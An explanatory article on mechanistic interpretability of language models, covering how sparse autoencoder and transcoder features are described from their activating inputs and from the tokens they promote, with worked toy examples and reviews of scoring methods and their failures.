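# Linking internal features to predicted tokens: joint input and output analysis in language model interpretability

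## What a feature reads, what it writes, and why the two were studied apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation. In language models, researchers usually study features, which are units or directions inside the network that they treat as one thing to explain. They can ask which text activates a feature and which next words the feature makes more likely. A feature that is active on passages about trade talks might raise the probability of "tariff", of "war", or of no particular word. In joint input and output analysis, researchers try to answer both questions for the same feature and work out how the answers connect.

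*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature by both what it reads and what it writes. A feature's activation must predict the presence of some concept and causally affect how the model expresses that concept. In looser everyday usage, researchers call a neuron or an entry in a learned dictionary a feature as soon as they can measure it, often well before anyone has shown that it predicts or causes anything.

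### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward layer), which works on every position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its own output, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a position is

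$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream holds the token's embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added, and it does no processing itself. In the paper's terms, which are still in use, a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by an input matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector back.

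The unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row per vocabulary token, follows the last layer. The inner product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. Formulas in this literature usually omit the normalisation step just before the unembedding, since for any one input it does little more than rescale the final vector.

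A vector can represent one token as input and raise the logit of a different token as output even in a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues use as their simplest case. Such a model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, so the embedding of "Barack" should produce a high logit for "Obama". The unembedding therefore does not undo the embedding, despite its name.

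### Keys and values

Most of the work on single units has gone into the MLP, where the two sides are easy to see in the weights. An MLP multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $f$ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each entry in the middle is a neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the computation neuron by neuron (leaving out bias terms):

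$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Neuron $i$ has two vectors, a key and a value. The key $k_i$ comes from the first matrix, and its inner product with the input determines how active the neuron is. The value $v_i$ comes from the second matrix, and the neuron adds it to the residual stream in proportion to that activity. The terms come from an older design, the neural memory, which differs only in that its coefficients must sum to one, so giving one stored item more weight leaves less for the others. An MLP has no such constraint, and hundreds of neurons can contribute to a single output.

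Geva and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a key that matches inputs describing a period of time and ending with "a", and a corresponding value that puts most of its weight on "while". A human reader can make sense of both, but they describe different things, since "while" does not occur in the input. Geva and colleagues conjectured that trained models work this way. When they tested this, they found that keys and values were clearly related in the upper layers but hardly at all in the lower ones.

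Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input weights (keys) and output weights (values) point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons clear information from the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. Such a neuron would suppress the words that best match its key.

Many newer models, such as Llama 3, use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors, computes a result from each, and multiplies the two results, so no single direction serves as the key. The neuron's output vector still serves as the value.

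### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are often poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so it assigns each feature a combination of neurons and the features overlap.

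Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can end up mixed without any such crowding. A model with one on-off neuron might face four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain of the next token after A but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the second neuron, which is mixed in both its input and its output because it responds to two situations and promotes two tokens.

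A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover cleaner units. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations from a finished language model. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ has many more entries than $h$, and each entry is the activation of one feature. Training minimises

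$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

that is, the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. The result describes every activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from an MLP with 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features; their largest had 131,072.

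Each feature again has two vectors. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is feature $i$'s encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature switches on. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older names in its terms "key features" and "value features". The parallel is imperfect for keys, because in a Top-k SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, whether a feature is on also depends on how well all the other features match.

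The SAE's training objective does not include the language model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues describe this as an advantage because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check on the feature. But it also means that a feature may not have an interpretable effect on the next token.

A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the input of an MLP and train it to predict the MLP's output:

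$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1 .$$

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each.

Neurons and dictionary features both have a direction for matching and a direction for output, but it is misleading to describe SAE features as reading and writing. A neuron reads the stream before the MLP and changes it. A transcoder feature reads the same vector and contributes to an approximation of the MLP's change to the stream. An SAE feature reads a vector and helps to rebuild that same vector. If it is active with strength $a$ and has decoder direction $d$, the claim is that the activation already contains roughly $a\,d$, and that the embedding or some earlier block supplied it.

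| Unit | Vector it reads | What its output vector stands for | Part of the model's own computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | residual stream before the MLP | what the neuron adds to the stream | yes |
| Transcoder feature | residual stream before the MLP | a share of the MLP's output, as the transcoder approximates it | no |
| SAE feature on the residual stream | the stream at one point | a component already in the stream at that point | no |
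| SAE feature on MLP neurons, as in Bricken and colleagues | activations of the MLP's neurons | a pattern of neuron activity already present, which the MLP's second matrix then carries into the stream | no |

An SAE feature can still matter causally, since subtracting $a\,d$ from the stream changes what later layers receive and may change the prediction. But the SAE doesn't explain how the model produced that component, whereas a transcoder feature is at least a hypothesis about how one MLP turns a pattern in its input into a vector in its output. The hypothesis may be wrong, because the MLP could reach a similar output by other means, so Dunefsky and colleagues check how much worse the language model predicts text when a transcoder replaces the MLP.

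They also compared how interpretable the two kinds of feature are. They took 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and judged them without knowing which kind was which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. For this test they trained the SAE on MLP inputs, reasoning that activations depend only on the encoder and that both encoders should work on the same vectors. The sample is small and the researchers did the judging themselves, but the more important limitation is that they looked only at passages that activate each feature. The test therefore suggests that the input sides are about equally readable, but it did not cover the output sides, where the two kinds of feature differ.

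### A feature that matches "deal" and promotes "war"

A small invented case makes the difference concrete. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary three tokens, with unembedding rows

- deal: $(1, 0, 0)$
- war: $(0, 2, 0)$
- tariff: $(0, 0, 1)$

Before the last MLP the stream is $h = (3, 0, 1)$. If the model stopped there, the logits would be 3 for "deal", 0 for "war" and 1 for "tariff", and "deal" would have a probability of about 84 per cent. The MLP's transcoder has one feature, with encoder direction $e = (1, 0, 0)$, bias $-1$ and decoder direction $d = (0, 1, 0)$. Its activation is

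$$a = \text{ReLU}(e \cdot h - 1) = \text{ReLU}(3 - 1) = 2 .$$

The feature adds $a\,d = (0, 2, 0)$ to the stream, which becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The logit of "war" rises from 0 to $2 \times 2 = 4$, although the feature reads only the dimension that belongs to "deal". The logits of "deal" and "tariff" don't change, but the probability of "deal" falls from 84 to about 26 per cent, because softmax probabilities sum to 1 and "war" now has about 70 per cent.

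A researcher who knows only when this feature is active would collect contexts in which the model favours "deal" and name the feature accordingly. Someone who knows only its decoder direction would multiply it by the unembedding, get $(0, 2, 0)$, and name the feature "war". The two labels share no words. Both are correct, but neither fully describes the feature, which raises "war" in contexts that favour "deal".

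Each analysis also omits information that the other could supply. With $h = (1, 0, 1)$ the activation is zero and the feature adds nothing, but its decoder direction still points to "war". As Lee and colleagues note, the activation rescales the scores that a decoder direction gives to tokens without changing their order. The weights alone therefore determine the order, but not the size of the effect on a given text. On the input side, "the dimension that belongs to 'deal'" is the dimension that leads to a prediction of "deal". Which words in a prompt contribute to that dimension depends on the embeddings and the earlier layers, and the prompt may not contain "deal" at all.

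In this example, an SAE on the same stream correctly describes the stream before and after the MLP, but not how the MLP changes it. Before the MLP, an SAE feature with encoder and decoder both $(1, 0, 0)$ and no bias has activation 3 and reconstructs $(3, 0, 0)$. The feature accounts for the 3 points that "deal" already had, while the stream remains $(3, 0, 1)$ and no logit changes. After the MLP, an SAE feature along $(0, 1, 0)$ has activation 2 and accounts for the whole logit of "war", but it does not show that the "deal" dimension affected that logit.

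The rise from 0 to 4 is a direct effect, which passes straight down the residual stream to the unembedding. If more layers followed, some of their units could read the new component and change the logits too, which would be an indirect effect. Dunefsky and colleagues show that, at the same token position, one transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the inner product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The inner product is fixed by the weights, so only the activation varies with the text. In the example, a later feature with encoder direction $(0, 1, 0)$ would receive $2 \times 1 = 2$, and one that reads only the "deal" dimension would receive nothing.

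### Why the two analyses grew apart

The two were studied apart partly for practical reasons. To find out when a feature is active, researchers run the model over a large corpus, record the encoder's output at every token and look at the passages with the highest values. Lee and colleagues note that this requires exhaustive runs over a great deal of text, and that privacy constraints sometimes make suitable data unavailable. Researchers can get a first idea of what a feature promotes without any text, using a single matrix product of its decoder direction and the unembedding.

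Researchers usually study a feature's input through a corpus and its output through weights, but this is a habit that the mathematics does not require. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder direction by the embedding matrix, which scores every possible input token without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", fragments of mostly Polish surnames. Researchers can also study a feature's output by changing its activation while the model runs on real prompts and recording how the predictions change. Both methods have existed for years, but, as Lee and colleagues observe, SAE research has largely kept to activations for the input side and weights for the output side.

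The two habits have different origins. Barez and colleagues trace the inspection of active units back to work on image networks and then on recurrent text models, where researchers examined neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or line length. Geva and colleagues did the same for transformer keys, asking graduate students to write down the patterns they saw in the examples that activated each key most strongly. Later methods automated this labelling with a language model.

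Output analysis developed from the logit lens, which a blogger under the name nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Nostalgebraist applied it to the whole state of the model at one position. Others later applied the same projection to single value vectors and then to SAE decoder directions. An early edit to the post added a section that makes the comparison with the input tokens instead of the outputs. Nostalgebraist credits this section with clearing up some confusion, but the output reading was the one that became a standard tool.

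A further reason, harder to document, is that the SAE programme gave people grounds to expect each feature to have a single meaning. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a good decomposition: its features should together explain a significant part of what the MLP layer does, each feature should have an interpretable account of when it is active, and each should have an interpretable account of its downstream effects. They added that the two accounts should be consistent, which requires analysing them jointly. This was comparatively easy in their model because it had a single layer, with nothing between the MLP and the unembedding. In a deep model, a mismatch between the two accounts could mean that the feature really connects different things, as in the example above, or that the projection is a bad guide because later layers change the effect.

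*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how firmly established the division had become. It sorts the methods for explaining SAE features into input-based and output-based ones. The input-based methods collect the text spans that activate a feature most, or also prune each span to the words that keep at least half of the activation. The output-based methods project the feature onto the vocabulary, or choose words by mutual information, a statistical measure of how much a word reveals about the feature. The survey lists only two methods of each kind, and its classification is evidence about researchers' habits, which need not match the structure of features.

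Shu and colleagues' formulas for input-based and output-based methods both aim to explain the same vector, the decoder direction. Even the input-based formula ranks texts by their inner product with the decoder direction, although the SAE computes activations with the encoder. This approximation is tolerable for an SAE, because its encoder and decoder both refer to the same activation vector. It would fail for a transcoder. In the example, it would rank texts by how much "war" the stream already contains, although the feature responds to "deal". The formulas cannot represent a feature whose input and output sides mean different things. The two kinds of method therefore look like competing descriptions of one meaning, and the survey reports that recent work finds the output-based ones more promising for controlling what a model writes.

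Researchers often see both kinds of evidence on one screen. Bricken and colleagues published a page for each feature showing its activating passages and its effects on the logits, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, uses a similar layout. Shu and colleagues reproduce a Neuronpedia dashboard that shows a passage about starch, food preparation and ancient cooking pits, with the strongly activating tokens highlighted. Beside the passage, the dashboard lists the tokens that the feature promotes, including "Food", "FOODS", "consumer" and "products", with scores between 0.64 and 0.71, and the tokens it suppresses, such as "wikipagina" and "alugar". Two histograms show the distributions of activations and logit scores. The common theme is plainly food. But no panel compares the highlighted tokens with the promoted ones, so the reader has to judge by eye whether "consumer" fits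 that theme or whether the feature also responds to text about consumer goods, which this passage doesn't include.

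## Finding the inputs that switch a feature on

A dashboard shows a single feature, but a dictionary may hold a hundred thousand of them, so researchers automate the interpretation, a method called automated interpretability. They sample passages from a corpus that activate each feature, have another language model describe what the passages share, and score the description on passages that the describing model did not see. The research group EleutherAI, which released an open-source version of this pipeline in July 2024, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

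### From a corpus to a description

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect passages in a fairly typical way. They run the model on 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens. Wherever a feature is active, they save that token with the ten before it and the ten after. For each feature, they keep 15 of these passages, the ten with the strongest activations and five drawn at random with a bias towards stronger ones.

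*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples the weaker activations more deliberately, sorting a feature's examples into four bands by strength and taking five from each.

The examples then go to the explainer, the model that describes the feature. EleutherAI marks the activating tokens in each passage. In one of its illustrations, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a good description would be that the feature responds to idioms. EleutherAI also tried giving the explainer more information, including the size of each activation and the tokens that the feature promotes. This didn't significantly improve the scores, and the explainers tended to focus on irrelevant details. But the scores only measure how well a description predicts activation, so an accurate remark about the feature's output does little to raise them.

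### What the scores reward

EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier that accepts some passages and rejects others. Its precision is the share of accepted passages that activate the feature, and its recall is the share of activating passages that it accepts. For a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also accepts "bus stop". Narrowing the description to "'stop' after 'don't'" gives high precision but lowers recall, because it misses "won't stop".

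Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring for neurons in 2023. A language model reads a feature's description and a passage, then predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A description scores well if the predicted activity falls on the right tokens in roughly the right proportions.

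Detection scoring is simpler. The scoring model reads whole, unmarked passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. EleutherAI draws five activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, 50 in all, and adds 20 random passages that do not activate it. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two groups. A description can score well by picking out the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about which token matters. Detection takes under 800 prompt tokens for five examples, compared with about 24,000 for simulation.

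Both scores favour recall because their negative examples are drawn at random. Suppose half of the 50 activating passages contain "don't stop" and the other half "won't stop". Given the description "the word 'stop'", the scoring model accepts all 50 and rejects nearly all of the random passages, since few contain "stop", so the balanced accuracy is close to 1. Given "'stop' after 'don't'", it accepts 25 of the 50 and rejects every random passage, so the balanced accuracy is 0.75. Both descriptions are wrong, but only the narrow one gets a much lower score.

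Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same point about simulation scoring with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and carries the description "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' scores rest on ten passages, five with top activations and five random. If a fraction $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that the random five expose the error is

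$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p .$$

At one passage in a thousand, that is about half a per cent. A description with a precision of 0.5 would nearly always get a perfect score.

One way to test a feature's description is to have a language model write new passages that fit it and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of its descriptions failed this test, though it could not rule out that the model writing the passages was at fault. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it at all. It labeled another as third-person singular verbs, but the feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

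### When the corpus decides the answer

A description that is accurate on one corpus can also be wrong on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before SAEs were in use. BERT is an older language model that turns a sentence into a vector. They called each coordinate of that vector a neuron and looked for the sentences that scored highest on individual neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering set built from Wikipedia, they were historical statements that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

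This neuron was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another. Tests with random directions support this explanation. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82 per cent of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80 per cent of those for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets of sentences. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction for anything.

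Researchers designed SAEs to find better directions than single neurons, but the problem persists. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines stay competitive with fully trained SAEs on four standard metrics. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far scores depend on choices in the pipeline, using about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

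$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

Values below 0.5 count as poor. Detection was the most stable of the four metrics, and it held up well with reworded descriptions (0.82 and 0.93 for the two models) or a different explainer (0.75 and 0.85). But its values fell to 0.15 and 0.41 with a different corpus, and to 0.18 and 0.07 even with new examples from the same corpus. The average score barely changed, so reporting only averages would hide this instability.

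Some of the variation between corpora may be real, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, because a feature for program code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain why the ten best-scoring features on the Pile and on C4, both collections of general text, overlapped less than chance would predict. The ICC also falls when features hardly differ in quality, so a low value does not prove that every score is very noisy. In either case, there is little point in using scores to pick out "the most interpretable features".

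The corpus also determines which features look dead, meaning that they are never active on the researchers' text. Of 300 candidate features in Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found 258 with at least one activating example in their sample of the Pile, but only 215 in their sample of Wikipedia, which held 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. At least 43 features would therefore look dead to someone who used only the Wikipedia sample. Larger samples help, but rare features in large dictionaries may still have too few activating examples for anyone to describe them.

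Some methods find a feature's inputs without a corpus, for instance by reading activating tokens from the weights or guessing a silent feature's inputs from a description of its output. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) instead generates text to match a feature's encoder direction. For 512 SAE features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature in 89 per cent of cases. In 31 per cent, it did so more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so a feature's top corpus example is often well short of the strongest possible input. But descriptions based on the generated texts were too narrow. They matched 38 per cent of held-out activating passages, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on corpus examples.

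### Strong activations, weak activations and silence

Researchers also get narrow descriptions when they show the explainer only a feature's strongest activations. EleutherAI compared several ways of sampling examples for an SAE on GPT-2 and found that descriptions based on the top examples did worse across the whole activation range than descriptions based on an even sample. But weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature mainly represents, so they are harder to describe and score, and an explainer given an even sample may produce a vague description to cover them.

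Even a description that fits every activating example can mislead, because the examples do not show where the feature fails to respond. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on text similar to its activating examples. To measure it, they gave a language model the examples without any description, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Leaving out the description separates faults in the feature from faults in its description.

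Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges compared the texts that failed to activate a feature with its real examples and rated 79 per cent of them "indistinguishable", nearly the same as the 83 per cent for genuine activating examples. The 82 features are only 6 per cent of the high-scoring ones, but the sample favours simple, frequent features. The researchers kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 they drew, mainly because the rest were too rare or stopped activating when the passage was cut short. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider.

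Feature absorption is one known reason a feature may be inactive on text that fits its description. An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages it from using two features where one will do, so a "maths" feature may be inactive on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature is active there. A researcher who relied on the description "maths" would wrongly conclude that an algebra passage contains no maths.

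### Testing neuron descriptions for precision, recall and causal effect

Huang and colleagues carried out an early and thorough audit of such descriptions. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and roughly 1,700 of these, the top 0.6 per cent, had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons from this top group. To test precision, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and use each one in a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

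Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, against zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore informative, but about a third of the strings that fit them did not activate the neuron, and they failed to cover half of the strings that did. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (correlation −0.1).

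In their other test, Huang and colleagues examined how the model uses a neuron's activity. For example, if a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its value with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The actual tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For these, they swapped the values of whole groups of neurons, which they chose by the confidence of GPT-4's descriptions, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activity tracked the relevant tokens.

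On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had no more effect than random ones, though number neurons did somewhat better. The neurons chosen by activity had a much larger effect on every task, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect. Measured activity therefore helped identify which neurons matter, but most of that information was lost when the activity was summarised in words. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

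These numbers are for a 2023 method's descriptions of neurons in a 2019 model, so they are not error rates for today's SAE features. But a small check of newer descriptions also found many failures. *Delphi*, EleutherAI's current library, supplied descriptions for the first 50 features of a Gemma-2 SAE. The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 38 per cent of them failed manual inspection. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were factually wrong or unreadable, and some described an input pattern when the feature was really about predicting output.

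### Revising descriptions and diagnosing faults

In much of the work since 2025, researchers try to refute a description before relying on it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, replace random negatives with sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, such as "bus stop" for the "don't stop" feature. They also break descriptions into components and refine them step by step in a tree, and report that this improves the descriptions. *SAGE* (2025) automates the whole cycle with language models. One proposes several descriptions, another writes texts to test them, and others examine the resulting activations and accept, reject or refine each description.

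Stricter tests matter most for ambitious labels, such as "reasoning". Researchers often identify reasoning features by looking for those that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that this method may favour features responding to verbal cues that happen to accompany reasoning. They therefore insert tokens into text to test whether the tokens alone activate the feature, and use a language model to look for counterexamples.

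A description can pass such tests and still fail to single out its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many features may fit the same description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example of five features whose labels all concerned coffee. For each feature, the researchers used the label to choose ten words that should have suited it best, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. They could not tell the five features apart by their activations on these words.

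When a description scores poorly, the SAE may have learned a poor feature, or the explainer may have described a good one incorrectly. These problems have different remedies, and Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, helps people tell them apart. It covers all 16,384 features of an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, it provides 20 activating examples and descriptions from three language models, with three scores per description. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the three explainers as a sign of reliability because there are no correct descriptions to compare them with.

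Users work in three stages. They first compare pairs of similar features, because some faults can't be seen by looking at one feature alone. In one pair, a feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both features had accurate descriptions, but the division between them was arbitrary. Users then judge whether each remaining feature's descriptions fit its examples, and finally assign a cause to each mismatch. A classifier is trained on their decisions and labels the features they have not inspected.

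Three researchers with interpretability experience each used DECODE for about two hours and labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand. The classifier then labelled the rest.

| Diagnosis | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | the descriptions fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
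| Missed syntax | the explainers overlooked a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | the explainers overlooked a topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | the examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

All three attributed most failures to SAE features that responded to no clear pattern, and few to the explainers. If that is right, better explainer prompts will not help much.

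The totals depend heavily on the classifier, though. To check the labels, one of DECODE's developers, aided by a language model, reviewed the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. Against this reference, the experts' own labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five diagnoses, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The three experts' pooled labels reached 0.62, but that figure covers only features that someone had inspected. A rule based on the automatic scores alone scored 0.36 and misclassified 58 per cent of the noisy features as well explained. The evidence supports using people to catch bad features that automatic scores miss, but it is too weak to support the exact totals or the diagnosis of any one uninspected feature. DECODE only diagnoses features and does not rewrite descriptions or retrain the SAE.

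### What the inputs leave open

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "noisy activation" may include features whose role lies in the output. EleutherAI had found such a feature in layer 4 of a Pythia model. It was active on function words and punctuation marks with no obvious connection, and the explainer failed to identify a pattern. But the tokens it promoted most were "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. The feature looks like noise when judged by its inputs, but "promotes female pronouns" describes it well.

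When a feature has a clear input pattern, a description of that pattern can also leave out the feature's effect on the output, and the omission is harder to notice. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about cats and makes the model's output more affectionate. "Cats" may perfectly describe when the feature is active, but nobody could infer from it that the feature makes the output more affectionate.

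More data or a better explainer would not close this gap, because the encoder alone determines when a feature is active. Suppose the "deal" and "war" feature from the earlier example had a decoder direction of $(0, 0, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1, 0)$. It would leave the logit of "war" at 0 and raise the logit of "tariff" from 1 to 3. Its activation would still be 2 on that text and would not change on any other text, so it would have the same activating examples, description and scores.

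## Reading which tokens a feature promotes

Researchers can examine a feature's effect on the model's output to learn what its activating examples leave out. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) defines two basic ways to do this. Vocabulary projection uses only the model's weights, while token change compares ordinary runs of the model with runs in which the feature is artificially strengthened.

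### Projecting the decoder direction

To project a feature onto the vocabulary, a researcher takes its decoder direction $d$, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies by the unembedding:

$$w = U\,\text{Norm}(d).$$

The vector $w$ has one score for each token in the vocabulary. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the top and bottom 50 tokens to a language model, which writes a description of the feature from them.

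They estimate that projecting all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2 2B takes $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, about 140 times fewer than running the model over 3.2 million tokens to find activating examples.

They also tried the encoder direction instead of the decoder direction, and the embedding instead of the unembedding. The decoder with the unembedding did best, but the margins were small. On Gemma-2 features it scored 0.41, against 0.37 for the decoder with the embedding, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The scores measured how well the resulting descriptions predicted a feature's inputs, which is an odd way to choose a method for reading outputs. A better reason for the choice is that a feature affects the logits through its decoder direction and the unembedding.

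Projection does not account for the computation between the feature's layer and the unembedding, or for how active the feature is on real text. Some features, such as those that track a word's position in the passage, also have no natural expression in tokens, so their token lists may be meaningless even if the features themselves are meaningful.

### Clamping the feature

For token change, the researcher runs the model on sample prompts and records the logits at every position. In a second run, the researcher clamps the feature, which means fixing its activation at a high value $m$ whatever the text. The score of token $t$ is the average change in its logit over all $N$ positions:

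$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \ell_t^{\text{clamped}}(n) - \ell_t(n) \right).$$

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and keep the top and bottom 20 tokens.

In the three-token example, the "war" feature has activation 2 when the stream is $(3, 0, 1)$ and 0 when it is $(1, 0, 1)$. Clamping it to 4 raises the "war" logit to 8 in both cases, an increase of 4 in the first and 8 in the second. The other two logits don't change, so the average change is $(0, 6, 0)$, three times the projection result of $(0, 2, 0)$. After the last MLP, no later layers can respond to the feature, so token change adds only the effect of normalisation. It can add more for earlier features, because the average includes any indirect effects through later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the two methods often led to similar descriptions.

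Measuring token change for one feature takes little compute, since it needs only two passes over about 1,000 tokens. But the clamped pass must be repeated for each feature, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would need clamped passes over almost 17 million tokens in total. That is about five times the 3.2 million tokens that supply activating examples for every feature at once. Rerunning only the layers above the feature saves some compute, but token change is still better suited to a shortlist of features than to a whole dictionary.

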